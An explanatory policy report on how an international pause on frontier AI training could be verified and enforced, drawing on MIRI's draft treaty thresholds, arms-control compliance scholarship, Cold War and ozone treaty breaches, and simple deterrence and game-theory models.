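# Enforcing an International AI Pause: Detection, Sanctions and the Use of Force

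## What a pause treaty would forbid and what enforcing it means

An international AI pause is an agreement between states to stop or cap the training of more capable AI systems for a period. Its advocates mostly worry about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they expect companies to build before anyone knows how to control it. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long argued that ASI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), by members of MIRI's technical governance team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward ASI, possibly for decades.

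A pause treaty needs enforcement because a state that keeps training in secret, or withdraws and trains openly, could pull ahead of every state that complies. If the treaty's advocates are right about ASI, one successful breach might also be enough to cause the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. Enforcement is whatever other states do to stop, reverse or punish a breach, and their options depend a good deal on exactly what the treaty forbids.

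### Why the proposals count chips

Current AI models consist of numbers called parameters, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. To train a model, developers pass huge amounts of data through it in batches, adjusting the parameters after each batch to make the output slightly better. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, which specialised chips do in parallel far faster than ordinary processors. Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting these arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

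Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the mid-2020s, performs at most about 10^15 of these operations per second. At half that speed, a single H100 would need about 250 years to train R1. Developers of the most capable models therefore run thousands of chips at once.

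Inspectors can count those chips, which are expensive and made by very few firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could check and enforce AI agreements, identifies the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors can monitor a handful of factories, but better training algorithms, the other source of progress, are harder to detect because a state can limit knowledge of them to a few people.

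The bottleneck in AI hardware may not last. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy because they were trying to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought the firms were "probably many years behind". Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because the longer governments delay, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and the supply chain to loosen.

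### The limits in the MIRI agreement

The agreement prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from the coalition's authorities, who then monitor them. Smaller runs need no permission.

A further limit applies to hardware. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, an H100-equivalent being the computing capacity of one H100. Sixteen of these chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule touches few private individuals. It also slows down anyone who stays just under it: at half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach the strict threshold. (They would reach the lower one in about two weeks, which is presumably tolerable because runs that small worry the drafters less.)

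These limits would forbid training new models on the scale of some that already exist. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, are both above the strict threshold, so nobody could train their equals again, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues defend the low threshold because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving, so a run of 10^24 FLOP will yield a more capable model in a few years than it does now. Because of those improvements, they would also restrict research into better training methods. Inspectors would have to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, since counting chips would not reveal a breach.

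*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is another version of MIRI's plan. It has the same thresholds at 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP and the same 16-chip limit. It also caps post-training, the further training of a finished model, at 10^23 FLOP, and counts any new training of a pre-treaty model as post-training. Parties would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into facilities declared to a new International Superintelligence Agency. States outside the treaty could not own AI chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to ASI.

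The versions differ most over who governs. The November 2025 report has an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. It can grow, but Scher and colleagues want it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The website draft, modelled more closely on the United Nations, gives the council 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a simple majority can approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site.

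This matters most when the suspect is a great power. A council of two can't form a majority against either member. In the council of 15, eight votes could, on paper, send inspectors to a site in Nevada or Inner Mongolia over the objections of Washington or Beijing. It is doubtful that either government would sign a treaty with that clause, and the two-member council looks like a concession to their likely refusal.

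### Higher thresholds

Other proposals set their strict limit higher, from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. The table illustrates how far apart the limits are. It assumes that an H100 runs at half its peak rate of 990 trillion operations per second, since chips in a real run seldom work at full speed.

| Size of training run | Time needed on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI, monitoring begins) | 2 weeks | 1 |
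| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI, ban) | 4 years | 64 |
| 10^25 FLOP (lowest ban elsewhere) | 40 years | 640 |
| 10^27 FLOP (highest ban elsewhere) | 4,000 years | 64,000 |

At 2025 prices, 64 H100s cost about $2 million and 64,000 about $2 billion. A state breaking a ban set at 10^27 FLOP would need a data centre the size of a large commercial one, while a medium-sized company could afford the hardware to break the MIRI limit. The lower limit is therefore much harder to enforce against training runs just above it. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" for each kind of control, the level of compute below which it stops working, and argue that the search for hidden facilities fails first.

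A higher limit, such as 10^27 FLOP, is easier to police because it permits all but the very largest runs. This is not a decisive argument for it, because a cheat who wants ASI has no reason to stop just past the limit. The run that matters may be a hundred times larger than the limit, in which case a low limit mainly provides a safety margin. The choice depends on how capable a model trained with 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP could become as algorithms improve, which nobody knows.

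### Rule, verification, judgement, response

People who say that an AI treaty "could not be enforced" may mean different things. Suppose a party to the MIRI agreement keeps 2,000 H100s in a building that it never declared. The *rule* is clear, since it allows no more than 16 outside a monitored facility. *Verification* means gathering evidence, perhaps from sales records, a whistleblower, or satellites and the other remote sensing that arms-control treaties call national technical means. Somebody must then reach a *judgement*. The government concerned may claim that the chips were awaiting transfer or that the inspectors miscounted, or it may refuse entry and leave the other parties to decide what the refusal proves. The *response* comes only after that, and could range from a formal complaint to an attack.

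A treaty can fail at any of these points, and fixing one does little for the others. Better satellites don't help if every government already knows about the building and none will act, and threats of punishment don't help if nobody finds the breach. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only technical mechanisms, such as chip tracking and inspections, and not law or sovereignty, so their conclusion that today's chip supply chain is controllable leaves open whether governments would agree to control it.

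Drafters can make some violations easier to prove. A government's intent is hard to establish, so the website draft has the parties assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at ASI. Similarly, under the 16-chip rule, inspectors who find a large undeclared cluster need not show that anyone has trained a forbidden model on it. Governments must still make their own judgements. If the agency finds that a declared training run breaks the treaty, it must give all parties enough information to determine for themselves whether a violation occurred.

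The parties to a pause treaty would have to enforce it themselves because there is no world police force. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this, including the United States and China, the states best placed to break a pause treaty. Under the first article of the website draft, each party suppresses forbidden work on its own territory and helps, or at least does not obstruct, "reasonable measures" by others against development in states outside the treaty. The measures MIRI has in mind begin with sanctions and extend to the use of force.

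Scher and colleagues think that a coalition that included both the United States and China could draw in nearly every other country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries stopped together without holding others to the same rules, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

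### Where governments stand in late 2026

No governments were negotiating a pause treaty in early December 2026. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had nonetheless urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for legislation that included measures to manage the pace of frontier development, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reported.

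In *Foreign Affairs*, the Oxford political scientist Robert Trager recounts that a leading Anthropic scientist recently said AI models could kill every human within the next decade (Trager 2026, cited here from a Greek translation, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). He adds that governments have largely ignored the appeals. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

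President Trump has taken the opposite position. "The United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes," he told reporters in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more. At home, his administration has relied on a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

He has still been willing to talk to Beijing. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. At the Washington summit that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange in November. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from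 US-China AI safety talks*.

Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced little on AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but VOA found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had urged the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is vaguer. Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported nothing about their content or timing. Press accounts of the meeting describe no separate session of the AI dialogue and no exchange of testing methods.

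Even the US-China understanding on military AI is barely a rule. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also does not cover training, which a pause treaty would limit.

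Specialists who follow the talks expect little more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trager currently sees almost no hope of a binding agreement on the pace of development and instead proposes an international standards body modelled on those that govern global finance.

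Efforts outside the US-China channel also stop short of a pause. A UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, though Secretary-General António Guterres used it to ask member states for a common framework on AI risk within a year. Britain, which leads the G20 in 2027, wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI that November. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not limit training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

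## How treaties survive some cheating

States breach treaties fairly often, and most of those treaties survive. Scholars disagree about why. Some argue that most breaches come from confusion that diplomats can resolve, and that a treaty needs only enough compliance to achieve its purpose. Others argue that treaties survive with little enforcement because they require so little that few states have a reason to cheat. An AI pause would require a great deal of states, so how much enforcement it would need depends partly on which explanation is right.

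### The case for expecting compliance

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), by two American lawyers who had served in government, makes the best-known case that states generally keep their treaties. It begins with the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark that nearly all nations keep nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. People often repeat the remark, but nobody seems to have supplied any evidence for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to score that record. The rival claim, that states keep their promises only while it suits them, is just as hard to test.

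They therefore take it as a working assumption that states generally comply with treaties, and give reasons to find this plausible. No state has to join a treaty that goes against its interests, and years of negotiation tend to produce terms that the parties can accept. Once the treaty is in force, officials follow it by routine, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade many colleagues. Governments also feel obliged to keep their promises, and react badly when others break theirs. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence with no treaty in place, the United States would have made some limited countermove, but building it in breach of a treaty would have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries.

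Chayes and Chayes think deliberate violations are rare and most breaches have other causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous, and there is usually no court to settle what it means. Some governments lack the money or expertise to do what they promised. For example, four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Large economic changes also take time, so compliance measured at one moment can make a treaty look worse than it is.

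A pause treaty would run into the first two of these problems. MIRI's proposed ban on large training runs is fairly clear, but its limits on research would leave much open to dispute. A government with weak regulators also might not know about a company's undeclared chips.

Since some breaches are inevitable, Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. They compare this to a motorway where the average driver goes ten miles an hour over the limit and the police leave such drivers alone. The acceptable level depends on the treaty, and they expect governments to be stricter where security is at stake. They also suspect that treaties have a tipping point, so that enough defections, or one flagrant violation by a major power, could make a treaty collapse. Short of that, they favour asking the offender to justify itself, in public and in private, until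 it runs out of excuses, and would keep sanctions for egregious cases.

### The reply: most treaties ask little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think this proves little. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than those in a neighbouring one, despite having 75 percent fewer rehearsals. The orchestras may have switched to easier music, so the finding doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, as she concludes. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom negotiate one that they expect the parties to break.

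Downs and colleagues define the depth of cooperation as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them. Either can gain for a while by raising its tariff again, but the other then abandons the deal for a set number of periods as punishment. A punishment of two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, so deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even the threat of never cooperating again can protect a cut of no more than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 percent per period, but the link between depth and punishment holds more widely.

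The historical evidence points the same way, though less clearly. The United States and the Soviet Union complied well with SALT II, their 1979 agreement, but it would have let both increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Countries cheated far more on the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which required more of them. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were nearly 36,000 tons, over the limit of 33,000, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from acting on the others.

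Downs and colleagues concede that their theory has trouble with three agreements that made deep cuts in arms around the end of the Cold War without enforcement provisions. They reply that these cuts may not be as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This reply is more convincing for the 1991 START agreement than for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can always reclassify a deep treaty as a shallow one.

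Both camps cite the same success as evidence. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were hard to monitor and tankers routinely broke the limits. In 1978 regulators instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance rose to almost 100 percent. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its owner some $20,000 a day. Both explanations seem right. MIRI's 16-chip limit resembles the ballast-tank rule because it also regulates equipment that inspectors can count, but the tanker case suggests that counting would not be enough without a penalty.

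By this measure a pause would be very deep for any government that wants to win the AI race. Such governments might need the treaty less if they believed that ASI would kill their own citizens too, because they would have their own reasons to stop. A pause might need only light enforcement if every capable government firmly believed this, but one sceptical government would be enough to undermine the pause. Downs and colleagues suggest that deep treaties may work best in small clubs of states that seldom have reason to defect. A small club would help little with ASI, because a state outside the club could also build it.

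### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American arms-control policy came to judge treaties by a test that allowed for some cheating. Congress began to require "adequate verification" in 1977. According to Chayes and Chayes, Carter administration officials described this as a practical standard under which the United States could identify significant attempts at evasion in time to respond. A treaty could meet that standard even if inspectors missed small violations.

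The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes this as a more stringent test with more emphasis on on-site inspection. But according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the arms negotiator Paul Nitze defined "effective" in similar terms to "adequate". His definition required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant breach in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* gave much the same definition in 2011.

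The underlying dispute was over what counted as significant. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, links "adequate" verification to the view that small changes make no difference when both sides already have huge arsenals. He links "effective" verification to a more assertive doctrine in which even a marginal advantage, or the appearance of one, has value. Krass thinks arguments about verification are often substitutes for arguments about military doctrine. Similarly, people who expect ASI to emerge from a modest secret project will want much stricter verification than people who expect it to take a vast industrial effort, even if they agree about what satellites can detect.

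Verification may also have to be stricter when the banned objects are smaller. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence think tank, argues that a treaty covering small, mobile and easily concealed nuclear weapons would need stricter verification than New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons. AI chips are smaller than any of these weapons, although enough of them to be useful fill a building.

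Both standards assume that someone will respond to violations. Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls this response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes. The next three cases show how differently responses can turn out.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet missile defences so that each country would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Large radars are the slowest part of a missile defence to build, and one deep inside a country could help to guide interceptors. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Around 1979 the Soviet Union began to build one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

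American satellites spotted a Soviet radar in Siberia in 1983. The White House published a study of Soviet treaty violations in January 1984, and *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a press report from the period, called the radar the most serious of them. Moscow replied that the station was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. But in an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar did contradict the treaty because its antenna faced the wrong way.

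U.S. agencies disagreed about how to respond. In 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations" of its own. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Moscow to clear up old complaints before any new agreement, and the State Department preferred to write clearer treaties. By August 1988 the U.S. government (1988) was demanding that Moscow dismantle the radar. Even then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed declaring a "material breach", a finding that can entitle the other party to suspend a treaty.

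Moscow gave way in stages. It let members of Congress film the empty buildings in 1987 and stopped construction in 1987 or 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. It dropped this condition in September 1989, and a month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Demolition began in 1990.

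Chayes and Chayes present this as a success for persuasion. Over years of argument, the Soviet government lost one excuse after another, while the ABM Treaty stayed in force. But Washington also refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) describes the demolition as an attempt to clear the way for that treaty. This looks much like the informal enforcement that Downs and colleagues have in mind, in which one side makes something the other wants conditional on compliance.

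The United States could be patient because a half-built radar gave the Soviet Union no missile defence, and a working defence would have required many more visible installations. But tolerating even a harmless breach can encourage the violator to go further. The Soviet Union had earlier placed radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States had tolerated this. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought this had encouraged the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk.

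### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which the government created in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The government understood the treaty and had the capacity to obey it, so neither of the usual excuses in Chayes and Chayes applies.

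Western governments had suspicions early on. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned this explanation, but some Western scientists found it credible for years. The scale of the programme became clear only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

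Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they did not want to weaken, and their experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to end. Russia agreed to further visits that September, but these dwindled and stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories to outsiders. In the 2020s the US State Department has repeatedly judged that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme.

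No state left the convention over any of this. That is weak evidence that the convention could survive cheating, because for 14 years the other parties did not know how much cheating there was. The United States also gave up little by staying in, since it had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Verification failed completely by either American standard, and the world avoided the consequences because the Soviet Union did not use the weapons in a war.

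### CFC-11

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas once widely used in refrigeration and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries had to stop producing it by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

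Later in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had admitted to using CFC-11, largely because it was cheap. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Nobody has firmly established where the rest came from, partly because the monitoring stations did not cover every region.

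The Chinese government denied that production on this scale was taking place, but it inspected foam makers, shut down illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about their level before the increase. The other parties never used the protocol's trade measures.

This is the case that best fits Chayes and Chayes. The breach seems to have come from private firms that evaded Chinese law, and publicity and better policing largely ended it. It also gives some support to Downs and colleagues, who called the protocol shallow because most of the early cuts in CFCs came before states had ratified it. Cheating became a problem later, among small manufacturers for whom the banned gas was still the cheapest option. The cheating did limited harm because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas released, so a few years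 of illegal emissions delay the layer's recovery without preventing it.

### How far this tolerance carries over

In all three cases, years passed between the breach and its discovery.

| Case | Breach began | Discovery | Breach ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1979 | 1983 | 1990, when demolition began |
| Biopreparat | 1975, when the convention took effect | 1989 | 1992, according to Russia |
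| CFC-11 | About 2012 | 2018 | About 2019 |

A pause treaty might do better, since none of these treaties had inspectors with a right to visit suspected sites. But a training run can be quick. The undeclared cluster of 2,000 H100s from the earlier example, again running at half speed, would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and reach 10^25 in about four months, though it would need about 32 years to reach 10^27.

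If a single successful violator is enough for catastrophe, average compliance is the wrong measure. Suppose that 20 states could build ASI, and that each has a 1 percent chance in any given year of starting a secret project. Compliance would average 99 percent, an excellent record for most treaties. Over ten years, however, the chance that at least one state starts a project would be 87 percent, if the states decide independently. Stopping nine out of ten projects in time would reduce the chance that one succeeds to about 18 percent, as would reducing the number of capable states from 20 to two. These figures are illustrative, but they show why MIRI wants few states to have the hardware at all.

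The argument holds only if a project could reach ASI with resources it can hide, before other states find and stop it, and if those states could not offset the result. The American verification standards assume that the injured side can restore the balance, for instance by building its own missiles. It could not do so if the violator lost control of an ASI or used one to overpower everyone else. A less capable system might bring a military or economic advantage that others could match in time, and the older standards would then make more sense.

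The case for tolerating small breaches rests on the opposite assumption, that a violator would need years and enormous resources to build ASI. If ASI takes a training run of 10^27 FLOP or more, the 2,000 chips seriously violate the rules but pose no immediate danger. Governments could argue over them for months, as they did over Krasnoyarsk, as long as they acted before the cluster grew much larger. The question of breakout time is how long a violator would need, and whether a state could withdraw openly and use that time, as North Korea did with its nuclear programme.

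A small breach that is safe to tolerate in the first year of a treaty may not be safe in the fifth, because better algorithms can reduce the computation needed for a given capability. If they cut it by a factor of three each year, a task that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^25 in four years. A cluster that would need 32 years for the task today could then finish it in under five months.

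The effects of small breaches must also not add up. The Soviet Union could demolish its radar, and the illegal CFC-11 will eventually break down. Inspectors who shut down a secret AI project can seize its chips, but they may not find every copy of a trained model, and they cannot make its researchers forget a better training method. A state that cheats several times on a small scale could therefore gain most of what it needs for a large attempt, even if the other parties discover and stop each breach.

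## When cheating pays: detection probability, gain and punishment

A government thinking of breaking a pause treaty has to weigh what a secret project could bring it against the chance that others find out in time. Economists analyze such choices with a method that comes from the study of ordinary crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) explains crime without special theories of the criminal mind. In his account, people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else. Criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

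### The basic condition

Let p be the detection probability, the chance that others discover a breach before it achieves its aim. Let G be what the state gains if the breach succeeds, and L what it loses if others catch it. Both are measured against compliance, which counts as zero. The cheat gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so cheating does not pay on average when

(1 − p)G < pL.

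Adding pG to both sides gives G < p(G + L), and therefore

p > G / (G + L).

Suppose success is worth 100 units. (This and the other numbers in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for AI.) If the loss is 25, p must exceed 0.80. If the loss is 100, p must exceed 0.50, and if it is 400, p must exceed 0.20. The required p is much higher if a government thinks ASI would let it dominate the world. With a gain of 10,000 and a loss of 400, p would have to exceed 0.96.

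Heavier punishment can thus make up for weaker detection, and it is often cheaper. Becker points out that police and courts cost money, so if offenders cared only about the expected punishment, society would do best to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely hard. For a pause treaty, this would mean employing few inspectors and threatening very severe punishment. But Becker notes that even for ordinary crime, juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is harsh. Governments might be just as reluctant to carry out a drastic threat against a major power.

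Deterrence also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. An offender who likes risk responds more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and the American crime statistics that Becker cites suggest that most offenders like risk. A government that thinks it is losing the AI race may also prefer a small chance of winning to certain defeat. If so, better inspections would do more to restrain it than threats of harsher punishment.

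The condition above assumes that detection stops the project. Becker's offender, by contrast, keeps the proceeds of the crime even if he is convicted and punished. If other states detect the violation only after the cheat has what it wanted, the cheat also keeps its gain, and cheating is worthwhile unless pL is greater than G. With a gain of 100, no detection probability would deter cheating if the loss were 25 or 100, and a loss of 400 would require a p above 0.25. A state that already controlled an ASI might also be able to prevent any punishment.

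Deterrence depends on the probability of detection, p, as a potential cheat perceives it. An informant whom nobody suspects can expose a secret project but cannot discourage anyone from starting it. Inspectors therefore have some reason to reveal their methods, whereas intelligence agencies prefer to hide theirs. Similarly, the punishment, L, deters only if the potential cheat expects others to impose it.

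### Small chances of detection add up

A secret project takes time, and the other parties get another chance to find it every month. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance each month. The chance that the project stays hidden for six months is then 0.95^6, or about 74 percent, so the chance of detection is about 26 percent. Over 24 months it is 71 percent. The table shows how long a project would have to last before the cumulative chance of detection reached the levels calculated above.

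| Loss if caught (gain = 100) | Detection probability needed | Months needed at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 5 |

The undeclared cluster of 2,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months. With a 5 percent chance of detection each month, the other parties would have a 19 percent chance of finding it by then, slightly too low to deter cheating even with a loss of 400. To reach 50 percent in four months, they would need a monthly chance of about 16 percent. If a run took the same cluster 32 years, they would almost certainly find it before it finished. As better algorithms shorten runs, deterrence weakens even if the monthly chance of detection stays the same.

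Using several detection methods also helps. If satellites, sales records and informants each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a project, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^3, or 78 percent. But failures are often related. Suppose that half of all secret projects are in countries so closed that none of the methods works, and that in the other half each method has an 80 percent chance, independent of the others. Each still succeeds 40 percent of the time overall, but together they find just under 50 percent of projects. A fourth method of the same kind would add almost nothing, so a method that works in closed countries would help more.

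### When the project endangers the cheat

So far the gain from success has been a fixed prize, but a secret ASI project may also ruin the state that builds it. Let r be the probability that the project ruins its builder, W the value of a success that does not, and R the loss from ruin. The gain is then

G = (1 − r)W − rR.

With W = 100 and R = 1,000, the gain falls to zero when r is 100/1,100, or about 9 percent. Above that level, a government would not want to cheat even if nobody were watching, provided it expected the others to comply. Below it, the danger still reduces the detection probability the treaty needs. If a government caught cheating loses 100, p must exceed 0.50 when r is zero, 0.44 when r is 2 percent, and 0.31 when r is 5 percent.

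The result depends heavily on R. A government that regards ruin as 100 times as bad as victory is good would stop at a risk of only 1 percent. Its leaders also act on their own estimate of r, which may be far from the true value. People who have just built a secret laboratory are likely to think they can control what it produces.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theorists distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, though the two look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and defects only out of fear that the other will. In Rousseau's original story, hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

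Which of these a pause resembles depends on the perceived r. Suppose two states can each pause or race, with no inspectors and no punishment. Each state's payoff is 100 if it wins safely, −100 if its rival does, and −1,000 if either causes ruin. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and for simplicity the risk of ruin is the same whether one or both race. The table gives one state's average payoff.

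| What the two states do | r = 2% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This state races, the rival pauses | 78 | −120 |
| Both race | −20 | −200 |
| This state pauses, the rival races | −118 | −280 |

At a 2 percent risk of catastrophe this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (78 against 0) or races (−20 against −118). At 20 percent it is a stag hunt, in which neither state wants to race alone but each would rather race than let the other win. The game changes at about 9 percent, where a state no longer gains by racing while its rival pauses.

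In a stag hunt, the treaty mainly serves to reassure each state that its rival will pause. At a risk of 20 percent, pausing is the better choice as long as a state thinks its rival is less than 60 percent likely to race. At a risk of 10 percent, which is just high enough for the game to be a stag hunt, racing becomes equally attractive once that likelihood reaches 10 percent. Verification could therefore be essential even between two governments that sincerely want to stop.

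If one government thinks the risk of disaster is 2 percent and the other 20 percent, the sceptic will race whatever the other does. The worried government can predict this and, in this example, would race too, despite its 20 percent estimate. Punishment needs to deter only the sceptic, but it must be severe enough to outweigh the gain the sceptic expects. Alternatively, other states could try to convince the sceptic that the danger is real, which would reduce the need for inspectors and threats.

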